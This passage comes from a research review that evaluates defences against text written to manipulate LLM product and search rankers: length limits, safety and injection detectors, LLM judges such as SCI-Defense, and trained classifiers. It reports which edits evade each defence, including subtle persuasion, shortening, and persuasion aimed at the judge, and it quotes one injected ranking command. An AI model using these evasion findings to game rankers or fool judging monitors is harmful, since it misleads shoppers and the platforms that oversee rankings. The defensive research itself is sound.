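To see whether an attacker could get around the limit, the team cut the attacked listings down to the length of honest ones, shortening both the original description and the added text. The length check then did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51. (An LLM judge could still tell the shortened texts from honest ones.)

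Shortening the text also weakened the attack. On these queries, full-length CORE texts put the target in the top three in 50.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19% for the shortened ones. The figure for the team's Amazon listings without any edit was about 7%. A length limit therefore removes most of the attack's gain, even if it doesn't detect any manipulated text.

A length limit may weaken the attack less if the attacker writes short text from the start. The team cut finished texts at a fixed length and did not rerun the optimisation under that limit. In Nimase and colleagues' comparison, the tree search prompt allowed at most 60 words, or roughly 400 characters, and tree search gained more than any other method. Adding a suffix of that size would bring a listing of typical length to about 1,600 characters, less than half the length limit.

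### Safety classifiers and injection detectors

Safety classifiers label text as harmful or harmless. Yu and colleagues tested an LLM classifier modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used open safety classifier. It flagged 0.2% of the reasoning attacks and 0.3% of the review attacks, compared with 0.2% of honest texts, so it did not help detect the attacks. The attack texts only praise products such as hoses and air fryers, which safety policies don't forbid.

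Llama Guard does much better on the prompts it was made for. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that its first version recognised 85% of the 724 jailbreaks in a stream of 17,297 prompts. Some of the jailbreak suffixes had been optimised to get past Llama Guard itself. Unlike a product listing, the prompts in that test contain a harmful request.

Prompt-injection detectors look for commands hidden in a text. DataSentinel (2025), for example, tests whether data contains instructions that hijack the model's task. Yu and colleagues argue that such detectors are poorly suited to ranking manipulation, because a persuasive listing need not contain any instruction. It also doesn't hijack the task, because the ranker is still choosing a product based on the listings.

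Neither Yu and colleagues nor Nimase and colleagues ran an injection detector, so there are no figures for how many edits one would catch. It should catch some, such as a StealthRank suffix for a blender that ends with the instruction to "promote this blender at the top of recommendation". But commands are among the weaker edits, and in the SIREN experiment they reached first place far less often than claims did.

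## Can a language model recognise text written to persuade a ranker?

Perplexity, word lists and length measure surface features of a text. A language model can also assess its meaning, so researchers have tried asking one whether a description was written to inform buyers or to persuade the ranker. These judges usually give manipulated text a higher manipulation score than honest text. But at the low false-positive rates a platform needs, they miss most examples of several types of edit that are effective at manipulating rankers.

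### One question about each description

Nimase and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, as their judge. They told it that it was auditing content for a shopping assistant, showed it one description at a time and asked whether the text was manipulative towards a ranking system. The prompt gives examples of manipulation: instructions or appeals to the AI, garbled token sequences, and exaggerated claims that do not inform a buyer. The model must answer "Yes" or "No", and its score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

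score = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

The team could set the threshold anywhere, because a text can score 0.4 even when the model's more likely answer is "No". They set it so that the judge flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that their keyword filter flagged. The last two columns of the table give the residual gain with the judge alone and with a combined filter that flags an edit if either the judge or the keyword filter does.

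| Edit | AUROC | Flagged | NRG before | Residual, judge | Residual, judge or keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank suffix | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Added quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Added citations | 0.93 | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Tree search, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
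| RAF suffix | 0.90 | 55% | 0.026 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Combined rewriting | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Tree search, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Summary for LLMs | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| One persuasive suffix | 0.80 | 15% | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Authority rewriting | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The judge's AUROC was at least 0.72 for every type of edit that substantially improved rank. It could barely separate text edited for smoother prose, simpler language or technical terms from the originals, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.60, but those edits barely affected rankings.

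The flag rates are much lower than you would expect from the AUROCs, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold and the judge runs at only one. A judge that caught nothing up to an FPR of 6% and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.94. RAF suffixes and combined rewrites have almost the same AUROC, yet the judge flagged 55% of the suffixes and only 31% of the rewrites.

Part of the gap comes from how the team calculated the two figures. They computed the AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, but applied one threshold to all five, although the judge gives honest descriptions higher scores in some catalogues than in others.

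The flagged rewrites were also mostly the ones that failed to raise their target, so flagging 31% of the combined rewrites removed only 14% of their average gain. Combined rewriting moved 22% of targets to first place, and 20.7% of all targets got there with a text that the judge passed. The judge also passed over 90% of the texts that reached first place through authority rewriting and summaries for LLMs. The shared threshold may explain part of this. The judge gave especially low scores to honest descriptions in the largest dataset, where combined and authority rewriting gained most, so edits there probably needed a bigger increase in score to reach the threshold.

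The judge did better against added quotations. The quotations moved 15% of targets to first place, but only 2.8% of targets got there with a text that passed the judge.

The keyword filter and the judge catch different edits. The keyword filter removed most of the gain from combined rewriting, which the judge largely missed, and the judge removed most of the gain from added statistics, which the keyword filter missed. With both filters running, no rewrite kept a gain above 0.046, though authority rewriting and summaries for LLMs kept more than half of their gains. Tree search with Qwen2.5-14B as the writer kept 0.081, the most of any method.

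Some of this improvement came from letting the combined filter flag more honest descriptions, about 10% instead of 6%. Even at 10%, the team had to run the judge at a stricter threshold than before to make room for the keyword filter's false alarms, which is why the combination did no better than the judge alone against added statistics.

### Scoring five persuasion devices

Yu and colleagues replaced the single question with a rubric. In their system, SCI-Defense, GPT-4o mini reads a listing's full text and the names of the competing products, then scores the listing from 0 to 1 on each of five persuasion devices. The devices come from research on influence, advertising, propaganda and deceptive reviews. For each one, the prompt contrasts ordinary factual use with manipulative use.

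| Device | Weight | Should score low | Should score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.25 | One certification, stated plainly | Several labs, experts and official endorsements |
| Social proof | 0.20 | A star rating and number of reviews | Claims that everyone is switching |
| Scarcity and urgency | 0.15 | A shipping time | Warnings that only a few are left |
| Comparative claims | 0.20 | A neutral comparison of specifications | An attack on a competitor |
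| Narrative purposiveness | 0.20 | A description of features | Step-by-step reasoning that ends in "choose this" |

The rubric does not cover whether a claim is true or relevant. Honest listings routinely give specifications, compatible models and uses. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a judge without the query and the catalogue would flag honest sellers for including these details.

The five scores *s*₁ to *s*₅ combine into one:

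*S* = max( Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ , *b*(*m*) )

*b*(*m*) = 0.5 + 0.6 · (*m* − 0.65) if *m* ≥ 0.65, and 0 otherwise

Here *w*ⱼ are the weights in the table and *m* is the highest of the five scores. The boost *b*(*m*) lets one forceful device make up for the absence of the other four. The system flags a text when *S* reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking.

Without the boost, the system would have missed the review that lifted the Gates hose from tenth place to first. The judge gave the review 0.9 for narrative purposiveness, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for everything else. The weighted sum is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.34, well below the threshold. The boost raises *S* to 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.65) = 0.65, so the system sends the hose back to tenth place.

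In practice, the formula flags a text when any one of the five devices scores at least 0.8. The judge scores in steps of 0.1. A text whose strongest device scores 0.8 gets a boost of 0.59, which is over the threshold, while one whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets 0.53 and is not flagged. The weighted sum can reach 0.55 without a device at 0.8 only if the text makes fairly heavy use of nearly all five. In the main test, 92.9% of the attacks and 0.89% of the honest texts had a device at 0.8 or higher.

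Under this rule, the platform can explain each of the judge's flags by naming a device, which gives the seller something specific to dispute. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a text using several devices moderately will probably pass.

### How well the rubric works on optimised arguments

The main test used the 1,152 attacks that the CORE loop produced, half reasoning texts and half invented reviews, along with 5,754 honest texts. Yu and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate validation queries, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three, and it displaced fewer honest listings than paraphrasing or shortening every text did.

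Recall was much higher on Amazon listings (97.5% for reasoning texts and 100% for reviews) than on web pages (50% and 77%). Web pages accounted for 70 of the 82 missed attacks. The missed attacks averaged 0.17 on comparative claims and 0.57 on narrative purposiveness, compared with 0.69 and 0.82 for all attacks. There is less reason to disparage a rival or tell the reader what to buy when arguing for an informational page, and the examples in the rubric all come from shopping.

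The web result comes from only 96 queries. In 63.5% of these, the target was already in the top three before the attack, so only 30 of the 192 web attacks moved a target into the top three.

A looser threshold of 0.45 also catches texts whose strongest device scores 0.7. It raised overall recall to 95.8% for reasoning texts and 97.7% for reviews, and the FPR to 2.5%. A threshold of 0.60 cut recall to 46% and 42% respectively, because about half of the attacks had a strongest device that scored exactly 0.8. If the judge scored every text one step lower, as could plausibly happen after a change of model version, the present threshold would miss more than half of the attacks.

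Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Recall, reasoning | Recall, reviews | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.20% |
| Judge only | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.89% |
| Without the judge | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| Without narrative purposiveness | 58.7% | 40.1% | 1.08% |
| Without comparative claims | 76.9% | 94.6% | 1.20% |
| Without authority | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.50% |
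| Weighted sum without the boost | 4.2% | 4.7% | 0.49% |

The judge accounted for nearly all of the detection, and the system's separate checks for perplexity and inflated relevance added no recall on these attacks. The choice of weights had little effect. None of the 200 random sets of weights the team tried lowered recall at the original threshold.

In this test, removing the authority device more than halved the false positives, and the system missed no additional attacks. The team kept the device because the system flagged all 240 appended texts that cited invented certifications, or invented ratings and sales. The team did not repeat that test without the authority and social-proof devices, so it is unclear whether they are necessary for the result.

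A simple character count had separated CORE texts from honest ones almost as well as the judge, so the team also checked whether the judge was merely responding to length. Among texts of similar length, the judge's AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.98. On listings shortened in three different ways, where the character count had failed, the judge's AUROC was 0.82, 0.88 and 0.96.

SCI-Defense still detected few of the shortened attacks, flagging 14%, 7% and 18% of them at the normal threshold. It missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that moved their target into the top three, and 109 at the looser threshold. The successful attacks that escaped detection kept about a third of the inserted argument on average. They averaged 0.54 on narrative purposiveness and 0.32 on comparative claims, so the judge detected the persuasion but scored it too low for a flag.

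### What the rubric misses

Yu and colleagues also ran SCI-Defense on their single-pass rewrites. Before seeing any results, they predicted that its rubric would catch four of these edits: added quotations, added citations, added statistics and authority rewriting. The table compares SCI-Defense's results with those of the single-question judge from Nimase and colleagues.

| Edit | AUROC, single question | AUROC, rubric | Flagged, single question (6% FPR) | Flagged, rubric system (1.2% FPR) |
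|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.98 | 0.98 | 76% | 70% |
| Added citations | 0.93 | 0.95 | 63% | 13% |
| Added statistics | 0.96 | 0.75 | 74% | 2.7% |
| Authority rewriting | 0.72 | 0.69 | 10% | 2.1% |

Invented quotations raised the average authority score by 0.64 and the average narrative score by 0.43, often enough to bring a text's score on one of the two to the 0.8 threshold. Invented citations raised both scores less, so most of those texts stayed below the threshold.

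Authority rewriting raised the authority score by only 0.06. The rubric defines authority as an appeal to somebody else's standing, such as that of a laboratory or an expert, but these rewrites mostly add words of certainty, as in "unequivocally compatible". The judge scored the confident tone as mild narrative pressure, raising that score by 0.15. As a result, the system flagged 2.1% of authority rewrites, no better than the 1.3 to 2.1% for rewrites that only changed style, for example by making the prose smoother, so in effect it did not detect authority rewriting.

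Adding statistics raised the social-proof score by 0.27. The rubric has no category for made-up numbers, and a single percentage or sales figure resembles the plain rating and review count that the prompt gives as a low-scoring example.

The single-question judge was much better at separating texts with added statistics from the originals. The stricter FPR cannot explain this, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The prompts, models and texts all differ. Nimase and colleagues used short descriptions, in which an invented survey result may stand out. Yu and colleagues used full Amazon listings, which already contain many numbers. No experiment has tried both prompts on the same texts.

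The single-question judge flagged all the StealthRank suffixes that Nimase and colleagues generated, while the rubric judge flagged none of the 1,776 that StealthRank's developers released. The single-question prompt mentions garbled text and instructions to the AI as signs of manipulation. The rubric covers only persuasion, and the system relies on its perplexity check to catch such strings.

SCI-Defense also flagged only one of 120 texts (0.8%) that list every conceivable user and situation, a technique Yu and colleagues call use-case saturation. One such text recommends a car part to hobbyists and professional mechanics, for cars, trucks, motorcycles and recreational vehicles. The rubric treats uses as ordinary content, and the judge is given neither the query nor information about what is normal for the category, so it cannot detect that the list is implausibly broad.

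Missing these lists may do little harm in practice. They improved the target's rank in 17.5% of queries, but rewrites that only changed style improved it in 12 to 16%, so much of the improvement may be ordinary variation. Six of the 120 lists moved their target into the top three.

Failing to detect authority rewriting could do more harm. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, the single-question judge removed only 0.005 of the 0.083 gain from such rewrites, although authority rewriting barely changed rankings in tests by Yu and colleagues.

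Li and colleagues argue that the task is inherently difficult because a rewrite that keeps the original facts contains no false claim or hidden instruction to detect, and the features it adds, such as statistics, citations and confident phrasing, also appear in good pages. The results for authority rewriting support this argument, but those for quotations and statistics show that a judge can find a signal when a rewriter invents material, at least in short product descriptions. Yu and colleagues propose adding a second check, which they have not built, to compare a listing's claims with the query and the catalogue.

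### Would another judge give the same verdict?

In SCI-Defense, GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, so it may have recognised its own style of persuasion. Yu and colleagues tested this by scoring 720 of the texts again with GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 98.9% of the flags but much less on how manipulative an attack was, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Because of this weaker agreement, and because both models come from OpenAI, the test only partly addresses the concern.

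Data from Nimase and colleagues suggest that using the same model as writer and judge can also make manipulation harder to detect. Their judge, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 60% of the tree-search texts written by Llama but only 22% of those it wrote itself, although the two sets raised rankings equally. This is one comparison, and Llama may simply write more blatantly manipulative text.

Edits made by people avoid the problem of shared authorship. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) asked two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether web texts had been optimised for generative search. Each model read one text at a time, without examples or the original version.

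| Kind of edit | Flagged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Flagged by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference manipulation attacks | 99% | 99% |
| Light edits to a small part of the text | 15% | 27% |
| Edits by human annotators | 4% | 7% |

Gemini and Claude caught nearly every overt attack but almost none of the human edits. Chu and colleagues suggest that some detectors rely on signs of AI authorship, which the human edits lack. Consistent with this, the false-positive rates for texts originally written by AI and by people differed by 26 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for Claude.

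This study tested detection of any optimised text, including harmless optimisation, so a missed edit is not always a missed manipulation. The low figures are still a reason not to assume that a newer model solves the problem. A model can also be too small for the task. Qwen3-0.6B labelled nearly every text as optimised, so its perfect recall does not show that it could recognise optimisation.

The wording of the rubric prompt also affects which texts are flagged. Yu and colleagues rephrased it and scored 180 car-part texts five times. The AUROC stayed between 0.946 and 0.994, but only 71.7% of the texts received the same flag decision all five times. Scoring with the same prompt was nearly deterministic, so the wording caused most of the variation. A seller whose text scores near the threshold could therefore keep or lose a rank depending on how the platform words the prompt.

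### Attackers who adapt to the judge

Neither team tested an attacker that optimised its text against the judge, and both say so. Their recall figures therefore apply to sellers who don't know about the judge or don't care about it.

The closest test in SCI-Defense used texts by GPT-4o mini, which was told to blend mild persuasion into a natural tone and avoid detectors. Although GPT-4o mini could not see the judge's scores, the system caught only 25.8% of these texts. It caught every text that openly appealed to authority or social proof. The subtle texts improved the target's rank in 21.7% of queries, about as often as the open ones. Only six of the 120 subtle texts moved the target into the top three, and the system missed all six.

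Research on political and online persuasion shows the same weakness. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues took persuasive news passages, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit arguments, and had four LLMs rewrite them. They then asked the same four models whether each text was persuasive, and measured the change in F1 compared with the human-written originals:

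- Asking the writer for a plain paraphrase barely changed detection.
- Asking for stronger persuasion made it about 5% easier.
- Letting the model write freely from a one-sentence summary made it about 10% easier.
- Asking for subtler persuasion made it about 20% harder.

The pattern held for all four detectors and in five other languages. Annotators checked 400 of the rewritten texts from different conditions and agreed that almost 98% were persuasive in the way the prompt had asked, so the subtle versions had probably not become neutral. The study did not measure whether subtle persuasion still changes minds or rankings.

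The results help explain why CORE's texts are so easy to detect. An LLM tends to exaggerate unless told not to, and the CORE loop rewards whatever raises the rank. A seller who accepted a smaller gain in rank could use a less exaggerated text, which would be harder to detect.

### Can the text mislead the judge?

A language model judging a text reads words that the attacker controls, so the text might influence the verdict as well as the ranking. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) studied models that rate how relevant a passage is to a query, from 0 to 3. They inserted one random, unrelated sentence at the start of relevant passages. GPT-4o still gave the maximum score, which the instructions reserve for passages dedicated to the query, in 53% of cases. Inserting the query's words into an irrelevant passage almost never misled it.

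When GPT-4o had also written the relevant passage of about 100 words, it gave the maximum score 98.6% of the time despite the unrelated sentence. Llama-3.1-8B gave the maximum score to only 0.4% of such passages. This is further evidence that a model can be lenient with its own writing, although the two judges also use the scale differently.

Tamber and Lin instructed the judge not to give the maximum score of 3 to passages containing random content. The share of altered passages that received a 3 fell from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over several variants of the insertion. The judge also agreed less with human ratings, as its average error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another. About 90% of the altered passages still scored at least 2, but this is less worrying because the scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among extraneous information.

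These judges were rating relevance, whereas a platform would ask them to detect manipulation. A relevance judge could miss an unrelated sentence because the rest of the passage answers the query. The experiment shows that a judge can overlook a short unrelated part of an otherwise good text, which is consistent with the low recall on lightly edited pages in the study by Chu and colleagues.

Persuasion aimed at the judge can also raise a score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues had 14 LLM judges grade incorrect solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence that used one of seven persuasion techniques. For example, one sentence claimed that an expert had validated the answer, and another appealed to the judge's earlier decisions. Every judge gave inflated scores under some of the techniques, by up to 8%. Larger models were not much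 more resistant, and warning the judge about persuasion helped only partly.

One of the 14 was Qwen2.5-14B, the model that Nimase and colleagues used to detect manipulation. Its average score rose in 40 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set, but never by more than 3.4%, or about a tenth of a point. Many manipulated descriptions may still lie close enough to a detector's threshold for a shift this small to change the verdict.

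A sentence addressed to a manipulation judge might also make it more likely to flag the text, because a claim that an expert has validated the text should score highly for the authority device. Neither Nimase and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested whether such a sentence would make their judge more or less likely to flag the text.

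## Can a trained classifier recognise manipulated pages?

An LLM judge works from a written description of manipulation and tends to miss edits that the description doesn't cover. A classifier instead learns from pages labelled as manipulated or not, then sorts new pages into the same two groups. But it may learn any feature that separates the labelled pages, even one that has nothing to do with manipulation.

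### Classifiers for attacks on cross-encoders

Researchers tried training classifiers to detect manipulated text before LLM rankers became common. In 2023, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages and search queries. They used three attacks on cross-encoders: PRADA's synonym swaps, PAT's six-word triggers and IDEM's connecting sentences. For each query and attack, they took a passage that a MiniLM cross-encoder had ranked between 51st and 1,000th, edited it, and kept the result only if its rank improved. This produced about 144,000 edited passages for training and 10,000 for testing, each paired with its original. Half of the texts are therefore clean, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

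The team fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa when it read only the passage.

| Trained on | Tested on PRADA | Tested on PAT | Tested on IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

A classifier tested on an unfamiliar attack labelled nearly everything clean. After training on PRADA, RoBERTa flagged 99.8% of PRADA's passages, 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. Each attack leaves different traces, so learning to detect one kind need not help a model detect another. BERT did slightly better when trained on IDEM and tested on PAT, with 61% accuracy, perhaps because both attacks insert new text.

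Filters that needed no examples of attacks were less accurate but more consistent. A perplexity threshold was right 61% of the time across all three attacks, and an older spam score based on how often terms repeat was right 59% of the time. Perplexity worked best on PRADA (75%) and was no better than chance on IDEM (51%), whose sentences read naturally.

A RoBERTa grammar checker reached 73% accuracy, higher than almost any classifier trained on a single attack. It had been trained to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, without any examples of attacks. Its accuracy was about 80% on PRADA and PAT but only 59% on IDEM, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unedited passages.

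### Why adding the query backfired

Chen and colleagues also trained versions that read the query along with the passage, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the paired test set from 98.0% to 99.4%. In a more realistic test, the detector checked up to 1,000 candidates per query, at most three of them manipulated, and discarded those it flagged before the cross-encoder ranked the rest.

They measured the resulting rankings with MRR@10, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if its highest-ranked relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

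| Setting | MRR@10 | Relevant passages discarded per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no detector | 0.392 | 0 |
| Attack, no detector | 0.360 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.384 | 0.02 |
| BERT, passage only | 0.379 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.345 | 0.13 |
| Grammar checker | 0.304 | 0.26 |
| BERT, passage and query | 0.280 | 0.29 |
| Perplexity | 0.273 | 0.31 |
| Spam score | 0.122 | 0.74 |

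Only the classifiers that did not see the query repaired the ranking, and every other detector damaged it more than the attack did. The perplexity, spam and grammar thresholds that best protected ranking quality discarded almost nothing.

The version of RoBERTa that read the query wrongly discarded about 0.8% of the unedited passages, or roughly eight in a list of 1,000, compared with 1.6% for the version that read only the passage. But it discarded relevant passages far more often than random mistakes would. Most MS MARCO queries have a single labelled relevant passage, so random mistakes at a rate of 0.8% would discard fewer than 0.01 relevant passages per query, whereas this version discarded 0.13. The passage-only version discarded 0.02, about what chance would produce.

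The training data explains this. Every clean example ranked 51st or lower, so few of them answered the query. Every manipulated example was a similar passage edited to look as if it answered the query. A classifier that reads both the query and the passage can therefore score very well by treating close matches as probably manipulated, but it would then also flag the best honest answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that their detector had partly turned into a relevance model, and recommend training on the document alone.

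Including relevant passages among the clean examples might also have solved the problem, but the team did not try it. Any trained detector that compares a page with the query risks the same problem, because ranking attacks imitate honest, relevant pages.

### Small changes in the training examples

A classifier can also lose accuracy when the technique stays the same and only the inserted text changes. Tamber and Lin trained two copies of ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, to spot passages with inserted sentences, queries or keywords. The inserted sentences were ordinary web text in one copy's training data and hateful text from the ToxiGen dataset in the other's. The rest of their training was identical.

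On two standard sets of queries, the copy trained on ordinary sentences missed less than 1% of the passages containing ordinary sentences, while the copy trained on hateful sentences missed about 25% of the same passages. Both copies had the same training on inserted queries, but in collections about climate and science, the copy trained on hateful sentences missed 10 to 12% of inserted queries and the other missed at most 0.5%.

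Clean text from a new source also caused false alarms. The copy trained on hateful sentences flagged at most 1.5% of clean passages in six of the seven collections, but 12.6% in the seventh, a set of informal posts about finance. Tamber and Lin suspect that it mistook the posts' coarse language for inserted abuse.

### A benchmark that controls for AI authorship

These classifiers looked for sentences, triggers and swapped words. Chu and colleagues built GEOFlagBench to test whether a detector can recognise web pages optimised for generative search. They count a text as optimised if it was edited for that purpose, whether or not the edit worked.

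The benchmark has 3,200 texts for 400 queries, divided equally among health, finance, technology and travel. For each query, the team collected a page published before October 2022, which predates both ChatGPT and the term GEO. They then made two more unoptimised versions. In the AI-polished version, an LLM corrected the grammar and phrasing without changing the content. In the AI-written version, an LLM wrote a new article from a summary of the page. The team divided this work among eight LLMs so that a detector could not simply learn one model's style.

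The other 2,000 texts are optimised versions of the human-written and AI-written pages, from eight families of methods.

| Family | Texts | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Style mix | 400 | Applies 3 to 13 styles at once, such as an authoritative tone or added statistics |
| AutoGEO | 400 | Applies 3, 6 or 12 learned rules about what engines prefer |
| Preference manipulation | 200 | Adds commands to the model, persuasive claims or both |
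| RAID G-SEO | 200 | Plans the page around questions that four types of reader might ask |
| Meta-optimisation | 200 | Rewrites the page, grades the result and revises it |
| Stealthy style mix | 200 | Same as the style mix, with an instruction to avoid obvious signs of optimisation |
| Stealthy AutoGEO | 200 | Same as AutoGEO with 6 rules, with a similar instruction |
| Human edits | 200 | Two people apply 3 to 13 assigned styles by hand |

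The team used 280 queries for training and 120 for testing. The test set has 602 optimised texts and 360 unoptimised ones, so a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.770. The best existing method, a simple classifier based on how often words and word pairs occur, had an F1 of 0.880. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, had 0.876, and ModernBERT, fine-tuned in the usual way, had 0.862. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, used as judges without training, had 0.776 and 0.771, barely above the score for flagging everything.

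### How AI authorship became a shortcut

Pangram's score is surprising because the classifier was built to estimate whether a human or an AI wrote a page, not why someone edited it. It was trained on a large collection of human and AI-generated text, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-written pages among the sources that generative engines cite.

A detector of AI writing can do well on this benchmark because software made all the optimised texts except the human edits. A perfect detector that flagged every text an LLM wrote or rewrote, but ignored light polishing, would catch the 548 texts in the test set that software optimised. It would miss the 54 that people optimised and wrongly flag the 120 unoptimised AI-written articles. Its F1 would be about 0.86, even though it could not recognise optimisation.

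Chu and colleagues therefore analysed pages of human and AI origin separately, counting an AI-polished page as human because a person wrote the original. They report accuracy, F1 and the gaps between groups, which together determine the counts below.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Unoptimised pages flagged, human origin (of 240) | Unoptimised pages flagged, AI-written (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
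| Flag everything | 0.770 | 100% | 240 | 120 |
| Perplexity features | 0.781 | 83% | 99 | 76 |
| ModernBERT | 0.862 | 80% | 3 | 33 |
| Pangram | 0.876 | 92% | 10 | 97 |
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 91% | 16 | 75 |

Pangram wrongly flagged 97 of the 120 AI-written articles but only 10 of the 240 pages of human origin. The word-frequency classifier had the same problem, although its labelled training examples included unoptimised AI-written articles.

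The researchers summarise such imbalances with worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across four groups in the test set (optimised or not, of human or AI origin). Pangram's is 0.19, because it was right about only 23 of the 120 unoptimised AI-written articles. ModernBERT's is 0.725.

Like Gemini and Claude, the trained detectors missed many of the human edits, with Pangram catching half and ModernBERT 44%. A small gap between how often a detector flags human and AI pages doesn't prove that it is fair. Several older AI-text scores showed almost no gap because they flagged nearly every page.

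### Intervention-Paired Training

An ordinary classifier sees each page separately, so it can use any feature that is more common among the optimised pages. Chu and colleagues' method, Intervention-Paired Training (IPT), also shows the model what a particular edit changed. It uses two kinds of pairs:

- A positive pair consists of a page and its optimised version.
- A zero pair consists of a human-written page and its AI-polished version.

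The model gives each page a score *z*, which converts to a probability of optimisation, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). A score of 0 means 50%. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*_cls + *α* · *L*₊ + *β* · *L*₀

*L*₊ = max(0, *m* − *z*(optimised) + *z*(original))

*L*₀ = |*z*(polished) − *z*(original)|

*L*_cls is the usual classification loss, which is small when the classifier gives each page's correct label a high probability. *L*₊ is zero only if the optimised version scores at least *m* higher than the original, and *L*₀ is zero only if polishing leaves the score unchanged. The team averages each loss over the relevant pages or pairs and sets *m* to 2 and both weights to 1.

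Suppose that a human-written page scores −1.5, or 18%. Its optimised version scores 0.2 (55%) and its polished version −0.9 (29%). With a threshold of 50%, the model classifies all three correctly, and its average classification loss is 0.38. The pairs still add to the total:

*L*₊ = max(0, 2 − 0.2 − 1.5) = 0.3

*L*₀ = |−0.9 + 1.5| = 0.6

The total is 1.28. To reduce it, the model must move the optimised version further from the original and bring the polished version closer.

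Suppose an AI-written article scores 1.0 (73%) only because it sounds like an LLM, and its optimised version scores 1.3 (79%). *L*₊ is then 2 − 1.3 + 1.0 = 1.7. Giving more weight to AI style would raise both scores equally and leave this loss unchanged, so to reduce it the model has to detect something that the optimisation added.

Pairs that start from a human-written page are less strict, because an LLM that optimises the page also makes it sound more like an LLM. A model could widen the score gap just by detecting that change. The zero pairs discourage this, because polishing also adds an LLM's style but must not change the score. The model needs pairs only in training and then reads one page at a time, so a platform can use it without having an unedited copy.

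The team applied IPT to ModernBERT and to Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model that writes a short analysis before its verdict. For comparison, they used gradient reversal on ModernBERT. This method trains the model to discard information about whether a human or an AI wrote the original.

| Model and training | F1 | Recall | Flagged, human origin (of 240) | Flagged, AI-written (of 120) | Worst-group accuracy |
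|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, ordinary | 0.862 | 80% | 3 | 33 | 0.725 |
| ModernBERT, gradient reversal | 0.897 | 86% | 11 | 26 | 0.783 |
| ModernBERT, IPT | 0.944 | 92% | 2 | 14 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 0.833 | 88% | 63 | 81 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, IPT | 0.883 | 85% | 16 | 27 | 0.775 |

With IPT, ModernBERT caught more optimised pages and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Qwen improved mainly by wrongly flagging fewer unmanipulated pages, and its recall fell slightly. The best model still flagged 14 of the 120 unoptimised AI-written articles, or nearly 12%, compared with under 1% of the pages of human origin.

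It is unclear which of the two pair losses matters more, because the team varied only *β* and never set it to zero. F1 ranged from 0.931 to 0.944 for *β* between 0.5 and 4, and was highest at 1. The team appears to have compared these settings on the test pages, so the best F1 may be slightly too high. Raising *β* from 0.5 to 4 widened the gap in false-positive rates between AI-written and human pages from 2.5 to 15 percentage points. This may be because every zero pair starts from a human-written page, so weighting these pairs more heavily does nothing to protect AI-written pages.

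Chu and colleagues ran the ModernBERT version on a second set of 281 page pairs for new queries. It flagged 250 of the optimised pages (89%) and three of the originals. The originals again date from before October 2022, so this low false-positive rate was measured only on human-written pages, not on AI-written pages that aren't manipulative. The team then used the model to estimate how common optimised pages are in live search results and to choose pages whose citations they would audit.

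### Light, stealthy and human edits

Existing detectors varied a great deal from one kind of edit to another. The table shows recall before IPT.

| Edit | Test pages | ModernBERT | Word frequencies | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
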